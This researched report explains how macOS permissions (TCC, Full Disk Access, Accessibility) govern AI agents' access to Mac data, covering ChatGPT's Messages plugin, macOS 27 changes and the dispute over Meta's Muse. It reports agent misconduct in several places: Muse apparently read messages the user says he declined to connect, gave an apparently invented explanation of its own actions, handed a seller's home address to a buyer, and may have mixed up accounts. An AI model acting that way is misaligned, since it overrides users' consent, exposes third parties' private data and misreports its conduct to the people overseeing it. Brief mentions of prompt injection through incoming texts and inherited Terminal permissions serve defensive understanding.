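# Apple's Changes to How AI Agents Get Access to Data on a Mac

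## How a Mac controls what an app can read

Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets an app read protected data across the whole Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. In a post on 2 October 2026, Apple announced that users would be able to grant it only through "very explicit user action", and gave the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*). Testers first received the change on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. That version was still in beta on 4 December, when Pandey (2026) described its newest additions in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

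### Why an AI agent needs access

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a user by reading files, operating apps and using online services. Unlike a chatbot in a browser, which works with what the user pastes into it, an agent on a Mac can fetch the material itself. Agents such as Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, search documents, mail, messages and photos, edit files and control other programs, according to Bergmann's *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (2026). By July, OpenAI had introduced a desktop agent designed to work across apps and files, according to SecureMac's *CrashStealer, macOS 27 Betas, Privacy Risks, and the Rise of AI Agents* (2026).

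Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when her sister's train arrives and add the time to her calendar. The time is probably in a text message, a forwarded booking email, or a PDF in her Downloads folder, so an agent that can't open any of these is not much use to her. Tsai, who develops Mac apps including the spam filter SpamSieve, argues that people install Muse because it is more capable than Siri, Apple's own assistant, and so probably want it to reach some of their protected data.

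To carry out the second half of her request, the agent also needs to control the calendar app. It can send the app commands through the scripting system built into macOS, or click and type in the app's window as a person would. Either method also opens a second route to private data, since a program that can operate Mail can get at what Mail displays. Apple therefore restricts which apps a program can control as well as which files it can read.

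### File permissions, the sandbox and TCC

A request to open a file has to pass several layers of control, and any one of them can block it even if the others allow it.

The oldest layer is the ordinary Unix file permission. Every file has an owner, a group, and settings that determine who may read or change it. Access control lists, which Apple added in 2005, allow finer rules. These settings stay with the file and apply to every program, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* explains. But an app normally runs with all the rights of the person who opened it, so Unix permissions let a newly downloaded photo editor read that person's mail just as the mail program can. These permissions keep people who share a computer out of each other's files, but they don't stop one person's apps from reading each other's data, which is why The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this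 privacy protection?* calls them too coarse for privacy.

Some apps run in a sandbox, which confines them to their own files unless the developer or the user gives them more access. The developer can build in entitlements, which are rights included in the app's digital signature. The user cannot change these, and Apple must approve some of them. The user can also pick a file in an Open window, and macOS then extends the sandbox to include that file. An Apple engineer who signs as Quinn writes, in a post at the top of Apple's *Files and Storage* forum, that this extension ends when the app quits unless the developer has stored a special bookmark to the file. Apple requires the sandbox for apps in its Mac App Store. It is optional elsewhere, so an agent downloaded from its maker's website can run without it.

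TCC, short for Transparency, Consent and Control, is the part of macOS that records and enforces which apps may use private data. Developers cannot opt out of it, and it covers every program on the Mac, even one running as root, the account that Unix permissions do not restrict.

TCC depends on a second use of sandboxing. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) explains that macOS applies one system-wide sandbox policy to every process, including apps that have no sandbox of their own. In macOS 15.1, the policy sorts files into around 130 classes. Most cover data that belongs to one app or system component, such as Safari or FaceTime. The policy can allow an action, refuse it, or require TCC's approval.

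### Consent and intent

A user can give an app access to protected files by consent or by intent. Consent is permission she gives by answering a prompt or changing a setting. Intent is permission macOS infers when she picks a file or folder herself, for example by double-clicking a document, dragging it onto an app or selecting it in an Open window.

In a 2019 talk to developers, Apple distinguished consent from intent by timing and scope. A request for consent interrupts the user after an app tries to read something, and her consent covers a whole class of data, such as every file on her desktop. Intent comes before the app reads anything, when the user chooses files, and covers only those files. It also leaves no entry in the Privacy & Security settings.

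Intent is the narrower and safer of the two, but it suits agents badly. Dragging a contract onto an app shows exactly which file the user means, but a user who asks an agent to find last year's contract can't point to the file, because finding it is the task. The Eclectic Light Company gives the older example of a search tool that has to look inside everything in the Documents folder, where nobody could express an intent for each file.

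Both methods also assume that a person is operating the Mac. If software could press the buttons, an app could approve its own requests. Apple therefore runs the Open window in a separate process, so that the app cannot click OK on the user's behalf. Since 2018, macOS has also accepted artificial clicks and keystrokes only from programs that the user has approved to send them. Martel, Yancey and Jacobson (2018), three Apple engineers, said in their talk *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security* that the rule exists because such a program can "effectively impersonate" the user. Apple had already protected some individual dialogs against artificial clicks, but by then the system had too many security decisions to protect one by one. An agent that works by clicking through other apps needs this approval, so granting it is more serious than it may look.

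### Protected folders

A protected folder is a location that an app can open only with the user's permission. Apple publishes no complete list, and Quinn warns in the forum post that the set can change between versions. The best account is The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* series of April 2026, for which the site built a small test app, Insent, and ran it on macOS 26.4. Insent tried to list and read files in each location, and to save new ones there, without the user choosing a file.

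| Location | Reading what is already there | Saving a new file |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads | Prompt for consent | No consent needed |
| iCloud Drive | Prompt for consent, with no switch found to withdraw it later | No consent needed |
| Removable and network volumes | Prompt for consent | Prompt for consent; one answer covers both |
| Time Machine backups | Blocked | Read-only in any case |

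In testing, protection was less consistent than the settings screen suggests. An external drive that macOS mounted during startup had no protection, while one that the tester connected after login did. Third-party cloud storage also belongs on the list, and presumably behaves like iCloud Drive. Apple deliberately lets apps save files without asking the user, however. In its 2019 talk, it gave the example of a file-transfer app that keeps saving into Downloads without a prompt, since a new file reveals nothing about the old ones.

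macOS shows the prompt when an app first tries to read these folders, then saves the answer. If the user refuses, the app cannot read them until she changes the setting.

### What Full Disk Access adds

macOS restricts access to mail, messages and Safari's browsing history more tightly than access to documents. People handle documents as files, but almost nobody opens the database in which Mail keeps its messages. Apple reasoned that only specialised software, such as backup and disk-management tools, normally needs to read such data directly, so macOS doesn't prompt the user to grant access to it. Martel and colleagues listed what Mail's database holds: the addresses of friends and family, private correspondence, shopping receipts, and temporary passwords for services whose real passwords the user has forgotten.

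An app needs Full Disk Access to access any of this directly, and the permission also covers the protected folders. Before macOS 27.3, it was a single switch that the user turned on beside the app's name in System Settings, under Privacy & Security > Full Disk Access. From 2019, macOS usually added an app to that list, switched off, after the app had tried and failed to read something; otherwise the user had to add it by hand. An app could not prompt the user for this permission the way it can for the camera. It could only open the right settings page and show its own instructions.

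Users could not limit Full Disk Access to certain kinds of data. Tsai points out that SpamSieve needs a user's mail but not her messages or browsing history, yet the only permission that let it read the mail also let it read the other two. According to Apple's support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* (2026), an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export all the files on the Mac, including data from other user accounts, without asking.

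Full Disk Access lifts only the privacy controls, so an app that has it may still be unable to read "all the files". The Eclectic Light Company stresses that it cannot override Unix permissions or access control lists, and Apple's separate protection for system files applies even to root. A program that runs with one person's ordinary rights is also still subject to the Unix permissions on another person's files, unless it has a component that runs as root.

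In The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) tests, turning off Full Disk Access removed an app's blanket approval but did not forbid anything, so an app with consent for Documents could still read Documents. Refusing an app access to a folder does block it from that folder, but Full Disk Access overrides the refusal. When the tester blocked Insent from Documents and then gave it Full Disk Access, Insent read Documents.

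### One request, step by step

In the example of the sister's train, the agent is an ordinary app without a sandbox, and it tries to open the database where Messages stores conversations.

1. The agent's code calls the system function that opens a file. Unix permissions raise no obstacle, because the user owns the file and the agent runs with her rights.
2. The kernel, the core of macOS, intercepts the call and checks it against the system-wide sandbox policy. The file belongs to a protected class, so the kernel refers the request to a background process named sandboxd, which passes it to TCC.
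3. TCC identifies the app responsible for the request and looks up whether that app has Full Disk Access.
4. If it does, TCC tells sandboxd to let the request proceed and the file opens. No prompt appears. The agent can now read every conversation in the database, and nothing in the permission limits it to the sister's.
5. If it does not, the request fails. The agent receives an error, "Operation not permitted", and the user sees nothing unless the agent's maker has written a message for her.

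Messages and Documents differ in the last step. For a file in Documents, TCC would next check for permission to that folder alone, and would display a prompt if it had no answer on record. The Eclectic Light Company found this sequence in the Mac's logs. The prompt appeared about 60 milliseconds after the click in Insent, and the tester took another two and a half seconds to agree. Once TCC had an answer on record, the whole check took about 60 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. For data that only Full Disk Access covers, such as Messages, there is no second check, and an app without that access "will just encounter a permissions error", according to Fileside (2024), the maker of a Mac file manager.

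Tsai quotes Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, who concluded that any app able to read the Messages database without Full Disk Access would be using a security hole in macOS that Apple did not know about.

An agent can get around the protection on an app's files even when that protection has no gaps. Mail, Messages and Safari all accept some scripting commands, so an agent can request information from Mail, for example, instead of opening Mail's files. macOS then displays a prompt that names both apps. Martel and colleagues described this check as a necessary complement to the lock on the database. The information an agent can get this way depends on which commands the other app supports.

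### Programs that use another app's permissions

Many agents have no window. Programmers in particular run them as command-line tools, which are text programs started from Terminal, the Mac's app for typing commands. Such a tool can't display a TCC prompt, so macOS traces the request back through the programs that launched the tool until it finds an app it can treat as responsible for the request. Apple calls that app the "responsible code", and the sequence of programs appears in the logs as the "attribution chain". For a tool run in Terminal, the chain usually ends at Terminal.

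TCC then applies Terminal's permissions to the tool. If the user has given Terminal Full Disk Access, step 3 above succeeds for any agent she starts there, even if she never granted that agent access and it isn't listed in the settings. She may have turned on Full Disk Access years earlier to get a backup script working. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving it on for Terminal longer than necessary, because every command then has it, including faulty or malicious ones. Attackers already exploit this by persuading people to paste harmful commands into Terminal, a trick known as ClickFix.

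The rule makes sense within a single app. When an app uses a small helper program, the user should see one prompt with the app's name, and her answer should apply to the whole app. Scripts are harder to handle. Quinn explains in a post on Apple's forum that macOS cannot distinguish what a script does from what the interpreter running it does, so a permission meant for one script extends to every script that uses the same interpreter. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts has this problem.

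A program started by a sandboxed app also inherits the app's sandbox. When nobody has logged in at the screen, as when a tool runs in the background on an unattended Mac, macOS cannot show the folder prompts and by default refuses any request without an existing answer. macOS 27 added the ability for a security program to limit its monitoring and blocking to processes that descend from it. A developer could use this to restrict what an agent's commands can do, but would have to build those restrictions.

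### How the Mac came to differ from the iPhone

Macs long lacked these controls. macOS 10.13 already showed a prompt when an app requested contacts or calendar entries through the official channels, but an app could avoid the prompt by reading the underlying files. macOS 10.14, released in 2018, closed that gap and gave TCC its current form. It also introduced the list of apps with blanket approval, which Apple's engineers presented that summer under the provisional name System Application Data. (One Apple document, *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, dates the requirement to 10.13, but the 2018 talk presents it as new in 10.14, as does Quinn's post.) A year later, macOS 10.15 extended protection to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, and removable and network volumes. It also required Full Disk Access for an app to read the contents of the Trash, and approval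 for an app to record the screen or log keystrokes meant for other apps.

Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* states that every third-party iPhone app runs in a sandbox, where it cannot access other apps' files and can reach other information only through services that the system explicitly provides. Unlike an iPhone, a Mac lets its owner give an app access to the whole disk, and many useful Mac apps depend on that access.

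### Why backup and security software needs the whole disk

A backup program doesn't need to interpret a user's files, but it has to copy all of them, including mail and messages. Under the ordinary rules, it would trigger separate prompts for photos, contacts and calendars as it worked through the home folder, then fail at the mail database without showing a prompt. Martel and colleagues gave this as the reason for letting users approve such programs in advance.

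Security software has a similar need, because a scanner must open a file to check it. The antivirus maker ESET tells Mac customers that they may see a warning that their computer is not fully protected until they grant Full Disk Access. A developer of another security product explains on Apple's forum that Endpoint Security, the macOS feature that such tools use to watch for suspicious activity, does not work without the permission. Disk cleaners, file indexers and duplicate-file finders also request Full Disk Access.

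Before macOS 27.3, an agent that needed to read a single conversation had to request Full Disk Access, the same permission as a backup program that copies the entire disk. A backup program follows a fixed procedure, so its user can know beforehand what it will read and where the copies will go. An agent chooses which files to open as it works, based on a loosely worded request and what it has read so far, and it commonly sends what it finds to a model on a company's servers. The Eclectic Light Company advises anyone who grants Full Disk Access to consider whether the app might abuse it and whether an attacker might tamper with the app at its supplier. A user who grants it to an agent also relies on the model to choose well which files to open.

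## Summer 2026: AI agents ask for full access and macOS 27 tightens its rules

In 2026, several companies released Mac agents that needed this kind of access. On 20 August, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search, draft and send texts in Apple's Messages app. Setup required turning on Full Disk Access. Apple had then been testing macOS 27 (Golden Gate), which closed several other routes to private data, for ten weeks. Apple did not describe these changes as a response to AI agents, and it had announced most of them before OpenAI's plugin existed.

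### Earlier requests for access

In March 2026, Anthropic's directory for its assistant Claude gained an extension that can read and send texts and search contacts. According to Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026), the extension works through macOS automation, and macOS asks the user for permission before it accesses Messages or Contacts.

Another Claude plugin, which lets a user text her Mac and have Claude reply, needs more access. Anthropic tells her to first give her terminal Full Disk Access, which also covers any other command she runs there. Strangers can text her too, and a message might contain instructions meant for the model. The plugin therefore changes its list of approved contacts only when she types a command in the terminal.

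OpenAI's agents began with control of apps. In spring 2026 its programming agent, Codex, became able to operate Mac apps by "seeing, clicking, and typing with its own cursor" (OpenAI, quoted by Cult of Mac). On 9 July OpenAI released a new desktop app that combined ordinary chat, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Work can use local files and other apps with the user's permission, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). To operate apps on a Mac, it needs the screen recording and Accessibility permissions, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Accessibility lets a program use the controls of other apps, and screen readers for blind users depend on it.

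Computer History followed on 13 August. This optional feature records what users do in the apps and websites they select, so that ChatGPT can refer back to it. OpenAI says the feature takes no screenshots and records no sound, and advises users to pause it during sensitive communications unless the other people involved have agreed. Meta's Muse arrived in September.

### Setting up the Messages plugin

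The plugin handles iMessage, SMS and RCS, so it covers texts from Android phones as well as iPhones. It runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips. OpenAI made it available on every ChatGPT plan, but only within Work and Codex. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) notes that it does not work in regular chats. Reports from the first two days describe the setup roughly as follows.

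1. The user opens the Plugins screen in the ChatGPT app and installs Apple Messages, which MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) found in the "Public" list.
2. She agrees to let ChatGPT use the message history stored on her Mac.
3. ChatGPT sends her to System Settings, where she turns on Full Disk Access for it.
4. She gives it access to her contacts' names and to automation tools. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* (2026), which relays these steps from Bloomberg, concludes that nobody would install the plugin by accident.
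5. She asks for something that requires her messages. One of OpenAI's suggested requests is to find birthdays in her messages and add them to her calendar.

Full Disk Access gives ChatGPT access to the Messages database, the file from the earlier example about the sister's train. The automation tools, Accessibility and AppleScript (the Mac's scripting system), let ChatGPT operate the Messages app itself.

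By default, ChatGPT shows the user a text's wording and recipients and waits for her approval before sending it. She can grant lasting approval instead, though OpenAI advises against it. Hall (2026) reported in *ChatGPT update adds Apple Messages integration on Mac* that OpenAI's guide also lists a known issue with tasks that disable approval prompts. According to Deep News' *Is the Mac's Security Promise Broken?*, scheduled tasks skip the confirmation, so ChatGPT can send a text in the user's name without showing it to her first.

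### Where the messages go

OpenAI told Sataua (2026), for *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request specifically calls for them. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT does not build an index of the user's history and that installing the plugin uploads nothing. By its account, the desktop app keeps conversations on the Mac by default, including any messages quoted in them. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, the messages in it are stored there too and may stay until the user deletes them. The messages may also inform Memories, the notes about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations.

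macOS enforces none of these limits. Since Full Disk Access cannot be narrowed to Messages, the user depends on OpenAI's software to leave her mail and browsing history alone.

OpenAI's assurances are also mostly about storage. It told TechCrunch that it does not save message content on its servers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*. But a model has to read a thread to summarise it, and ChatGPT's models run on remote servers, so the text presumably goes there even if OpenAI keeps no copy. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* objected that the release notes do not specify which parts of a conversation leave the Mac for processing.

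### People who never installed it

The strongest objections were about the privacy of the other people in the conversations. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, told Sataua that the people he texts would never know if he had given a third party access to his Messages app. A group chat member who installs the plugin exposes what everyone else wrote.

Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, called the word "a little too strong", because spyware takes information without permission and this feature stays off until the user approves it. They disagree partly because Richardson was considering the Mac owner's permission, while Walsh was talking about her correspondents, who approved nothing. Anyone in a conversation could always have taken a screenshot or pasted a text into ChatGPT, but doing that for years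 of conversations would have been far more work.

Both men accept that the plugin leaves Apple's encryption intact. End-to-end encryption protects a message between devices, and the recipient's Mac must decrypt it to display it. Richardson still thought that giving an AI company access to the decrypted text loses many of the benefits of encryption. Walsh worried about copies because, although Apple cannot hand over the content of an end-to-end encrypted conversation, the authorities could ask for it from another company that had stored it. How much this matters depends on how many users store their conversations in the cloud, which OpenAI has made optional.

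### An awkward release for Apple

OpenAI told Sataua that the plugin uses existing macOS capabilities and no interface that Apple built for ChatGPT, so OpenAI did not need Apple's cooperation. The iPhone's sandbox would block this approach.

When the Beeper Mini app connected Android phones to iMessage, Apple kept disabling the connection until Beeper gave up. Engadget cited this as a precedent, but Deep News pointed out that Apple could block Beeper from its own servers. ChatGPT reads a database on the user's disk, with the user's permission. The Next Web saw no obvious way for Apple to block this without changing how macOS grants access to that database, which would also break legitimate software. Deep News thought tighter permissions were the most likely response, and suggested that Apple might take the Messages database out of Full Disk Access and give it a separate permission. Apple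 could in theory also revoke the certificate that lets OpenAI's apps run on Macs, but the two companies still had a partnership to protect, with ChatGPT built into Siri.

That partnership was already under strain. In July Apple had sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, partly by hiring Apple's staff. OpenAI denies the accusation. Ari Weinstein, who announced the Messages plugin for OpenAI, had co-created the automation app that Apple bought in 2017 and turned into Shortcuts. In June 2024 Apple had demonstrated a Siri that could find information across a user's apps, but more than two years later it had still not released one that could search their messages.

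Some commentary was hostile. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now control Messages on the Mac for some reason* (2026) told readers to "hand OpenAI your house keys while you're at it". Sataua asked Apple whether it had expected agents to use these permissions to read messages and whether it was considering more safeguards. Apple did not immediately reply.

### macOS 27 and the permissions database

Apple announced macOS 27 on 8 June and immediately gave developers a test version. The release notes, which Tsai quotes in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026), describe two changes to how apps access private data. Neither entry gives a reason or mentions AI agents.

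One of them concerns the databases where TCC stores permissions, one for each user and one for the whole Mac. In earlier versions, an app with Full Disk Access could access the user's database. An attacker with that access could change the user's privacy settings there to gain permissions she had never given, such as use of the microphone. According to the release notes, apps can no longer access the local TCC database directly.

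An outside developer quoted by Tsai found that Apple had moved the user's database to a protected system folder, and called this a "great move" against attackers with Full Disk Access. A reader of Tsai's blog added that the Mac-wide database had not moved. Both files can still be changed if the owner turns off System Integrity Protection, Apple's protection for system files.

### Other developers' app data

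The other entry in the release notes affects data containers, the folders where macOS keeps the files of sandboxed apps. Apps from one developer can also share a group container. Starting with macOS 15, an app that tried to read another developer's container triggered a prompt that let the user allow access. macOS 27 blocks access without a prompt, and the user can allow it only in the Privacy & Security settings. Apps from the same developer account can still share data.

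When a user switches to a new notes app and tries to import her old notes, macOS 26 shows a prompt and lets her click Allow. On macOS 27 the import fails, and she may conclude that her notes are gone. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, a post for Mac developers, explains why the new app may not detect the cause either. When an app requests a group container's location, macOS returns a plausible one even if the app has no right to open it. macOS denies access only when the app tries to read a file, and the denial can look like missing data.

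According to the post, the restriction will probably cause trouble for backup programs as well as import tools. The post also describes a less obvious case, where one company buys an app from another and moves it to its own developer account. Two apps that used to share data then belong to different developers, and the sharing stops even though nobody has changed the code. Apple kept the restriction in the finished version of macOS 27.

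Apps can still open such files when the user selects them, which helps with importing notes but seldom suits an agent. Some programs, including many command-line tools, lack a bundle identifier, the label macOS uses to recognise an app. According to the post, Apple's stopgap for these programs is temporary Full Disk Access. Removing a narrower form of access could therefore lead users to grant the broadest permission.

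### Support folders of ordinary apps

Apps without a sandbox usually keep their data in the Application Support folder in the user's Library, where other apps have long been able to read it freely. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai quotes a researcher who noticed by accident that on macOS 27 Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, where the browser keeps a user's history and saved logins. Terminal could still open the neighbouring folder of MacPass, a password manager.

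The researcher traced the difference to a list of apps that is built into sandboxd, a background process. macOS gives the apps on this list the protection it already gave to sandboxed apps' containers. Apple seems to plan to update the list through XProtect, its built-in defence against malware, without waiting for a new version of macOS. The researcher had seen no documentation of this, so the finding rests on outside analysis.

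The protection stops a malicious program from copying a Firefox profile, but it also blocks some ordinary work. Readers of Tsai's blog complained that Firefox's folder contains settings files meant to be edited by hand and backups that a user may need to move when something goes wrong. They knew of no way to opt out.

### Administrators and the Accessibility permission

Companies that manage their employees' Macs can change settings remotely with configuration profiles. A profile could previously give an app the Accessibility permission without prompting the employee, and makers of security and monitoring software relied on this. In the Apple developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an administrator reported that a profile for the security product Digital Guardian no longer worked on a test version of macOS 27. Quinn, the Apple engineer, replied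 with a passage from Apple's documentation stating that this use of profiles was deprecated (marked for removal) in macOS 26.2 and was being removed in 27.0.

The replacement depends on the employee's consent. In another thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a developer explained that the employee sees a single prompt with "Allow" already selected, and can decline. Developers objected that a company cannot rely on a security tool that its staff may refuse or switch off. Some of their products also run in the background and have no window from which to start the request. Quinn said the change was deliberate and wrote, "We really want the user to be in control here."

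The effect of the profiles changed between test versions. In beta 5, one team found that macOS accepted the profile but ignored the Accessibility part, so an administrator checking the Mac would see a permission that did not work. Another team started from a freshly erased Mac and found that the permission worked until someone switched it off and on again. In beta 6, Apple renamed the permission Device Control and Data Access. Developers then reported that profiles could grant it, but that the employee could withdraw it. According to the documentation Quinn quoted, profiles could no longer grant the permission at all, but the developers' tests suggest only that companies could no longer lock it on for ordinary apps.

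In beta 5, a company could still use a profile to give an app Full Disk Access without asking the person who used the Mac. The team whose Accessibility setting had no effect in that version checked the permissions macOS had applied and found Full Disk Access from the same profile among them.

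## September 2026: The complaint that Meta's Muse read private messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.* magazine, wrote that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, had read private messages on his Mac although he had declined to connect them. Meta replied that Muse cannot do this unless the user turns on two separate settings. Two Mac developers who looked into the claim concluded that macOS would have blocked Muse from the Messages database unless it had Full Disk Access. They did not explain why Aten found Messages connected in Muse's settings.

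### What Muse does

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September for iPhones, Android phones and the web, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On 20 September, Hutchinson (2026) reported the launch of the Mac app in *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac*. The app was only days old when Aten complained.

Muse can fill in web forms, send email, book travel and negotiate bills. To do this, it needs access to the user's inbox, calendar and a payment card (Gear Live, *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File*, 2026). It keeps working after the user closes the app and makes suggestions without being asked, so a suggestion may be the user's first sign that Muse has seen something.

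The agent itself runs on Meta's computers. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud with its own browser, which also stores the user's data and passwords. If Muse acts on a text message from the user's Mac, the text presumably leaves the Mac. According to Fast Company Middle East, Meta says it keeps conversations and the contents of the virtual machine away from its advertising systems, and will introduce a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine. By default, Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models, though they can opt out.

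### Two settings, enforced by two companies

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied to Aten on X in late September. "You have to enable both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector," he wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). He added that users can withdraw access at any time.

Connectors are Muse's links to other apps and services. Meta says users choose which ones to connect and how much access to give each. With email, for example, a user can let Muse read messages but not send them.

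The Messages connector is a setting inside Muse, so only Meta's software enforces it. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, whatever Muse's settings are. The two can be on or off independently:

| Full Disk Access | Messages connector | Can Muse read the Messages database? |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Yes |
| On | Off | macOS allows it; Meta says Muse does not |
| Off | On | No, macOS blocks it |
| Off | Off | No, macOS blocks it |

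The second row is a privacy concern because a user who has given Muse Full Disk Access for another purpose, such as searching her files, can rely only on Meta's assurance that declining the connector keeps her messages private.

### Aten's account

Aten was talking about the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his co-host on the podcast *Primary Technology*. Moments later Muse sent him a push notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to put together research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. In passages that TechRadar quoted on 23 September, Aten wrote that he had not asked for any of this and remembered "explicitly choosing" not to give Muse access.

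Muse's first explanation was that it had read his notifications. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) considers this a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. A model's account of what it did is weak evidence in any case, because the model can produce a plausible explanation without using any record of its actions.

Aten then looked at Muse's settings and found Messages enabled. He also claimed that Muse had uploaded his Messages database, which goes further than claiming it had read a conversation.

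Aten's account is least clear about Full Disk Access. Reuters reported on 3 October that he said he had not enabled it. But Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, read Aten's second article as suggesting that he had turned it on and later off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer found the sequence of events confusing and stressed that Aten does not say this explicitly.

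If the permission was on when Muse read the conversation with Robles, that explains how Muse got access. If Aten had already turned it off, or had never turned it on, then either Muse found another way to the text or something in macOS went wrong.

Aten answered Meta's defence in that second article. The headline was a complaint that Meta kept apologising for Muse with explanations that missed the point. Aten repeated that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" and that the connector was on anyway. Stone had described what a user has to do before Muse can read messages, and Aten objected that he had not done it.

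### Whether macOS failed to protect the messages

Reece, who develops the Mac version of the blogging service Micro.blog, tested the claim on his own computer. His app, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox, so macOS applies the same controls to both. He added code that tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked the attempt because the app did not have Full Disk Access.

He then built a prototype that tried to read the database through another app with Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. macOS prompted him to confirm that his app could control Terminal, and he thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

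The Mac developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events in Aten's articles and, like Heer, found the description confusing. He concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, "then Aten granted Full Disk Access to Muse at some point", and that no other explanation was plausible.

Neither developer could examine Aten's Mac as it was at the time, and Reece tested his own app instead of Muse, so their results can't rule out an unknown flaw in macOS. But a flaw is a poor explanation, because Meta would have had to find a hole that Apple had missed and exploit it in a mass-market app to get data that many users would have given it if asked.

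Suppose instead that Heer read the second article correctly, and Aten did turn Full Disk Access on and then off. Muse might have gone on using his messages for two fairly ordinary reasons:

- The change may not have taken effect at once. The documentation for macos-messages, a tool that reads the same database, tells users to restart their terminal app completely after turning on Full Disk Access, because the change does nothing until then. If the same is true of turning it off, an app that was still running could have kept its access.
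- Muse may already have had copies. Turning off a permission stops an app from reading more, but it does not delete what the app has already sent to a server. Old copies would not, however, explain a notification about a conversation that had taken place moments earlier.

Johnson's conclusion also depends on Muse having uploaded the database. Muse could have seen the conversation without opening the database, because a program with the Accessibility permission can read what other apps display. In November Reuters described such a method on Macs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). This would fit Aten's statement that he never enabled Full Disk Access, but not his claim about the upload. Whether it happened on his Mac is conjecture. Even if it did, macOS would have worked as designed, since the user has to approve Accessibility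 too.

There is strong evidence that macOS did not give Muse access to the database without permission, but weaker evidence on whether Muse got the text from it.

### Whether Muse ignored Aten's choice

There is much less evidence on this question. Aten remembers declining the connector, but he later saw that it was on. He may have misremembered, or turned it on by accident while setting up a new app with many permissions. Or a fault in Muse may have turned the connector on without his input, or prevented his refusal from being saved.

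Reece's and Johnson's work doesn't help to choose between these, because macOS plays no part in the connector. Stone's reply doesn't help either, because he described how Muse is supposed to behave, and a fault could have made it behave differently for one user. A record of when the connector was switched on for Aten's account, and by what action, could settle the matter, but presumably only Meta could have one.

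Reece thought it would be very hard to establish afterward what went wrong. He was "pretty confident" that Muse does not read the database without permission, but he expected that no technical evidence from Meta would reassure people, given the company's history of privacy violations. He noted that many people still believe, also without evidence, that Instagram listens through their phone's microphone to choose advertisements.

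Later reporting makes a fault in Muse somewhat easier to believe. On 18 November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees raised concerns about things Muse had done unprompted. They worried that it could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. These posts are a reason not to assume that Muse always followed its settings, though they aren't evidence about Aten's connector in particular.

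Muse had also shared information it should not have in a case where its access was not in dispute. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* recounts how a man asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left without it, because Muse had not told the seller that anyone was coming.

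### Whether users understood what they had granted

Whatever his settings were, Aten did not expect Muse to read his conversations. If Johnson is right, Aten had at some point turned on a permission that covers every message on the Mac, and had either forgotten it or not realised what it included. Declining to connect Messages in Muse could easily have added to the misunderstanding, since a person who has just done that has little reason to think that a separate setting called Full Disk Access, whose name doesn't mention messages, also gives access to them.

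Aten is only one user, and Aten's account is confusing. Reuters' November investigation provides better evidence that people misjudge these permissions. Staff of the encrypted messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute helped with its tests. On Android, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages although the user had never connected Signal to it. It got the text from push notifications, which it had permission to read and which often show a preview of the message. Bot Mutiny notes that this did not involve breaking Signal's encryption.

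One of Meta's employees had been surprised in the same way outside a test. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reported that Muse sent her personal phone a reminder to answer a message from her sister on Signal. If Meta's own employees did not foresee this, other users probably did not either.

The Android tests also make Muse's first explanation to Aten, that it had read his notifications, more plausible than Reece allowed in September. The tests used a different system, so they don't show that the explanation was true, but they do show that a list of connected apps is an unreliable guide to what Muse can read. Stone had told Mac users that Muse "can't read your Messages unless you do this". That may well be correct for the Messages database, but an agent can also get an app's messages from whatever displays them.

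Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples in the November report isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. He and the surprised employees could both be right, because a user who lets Muse read notifications has explicitly granted that permission but may never have considered that her sister's Signal messages arrive as notifications.

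The same requests failed when Reuters tested them on the iPhone. Apple said a macOS update had restricted the Accessibility route and added permissions aimed at agents.

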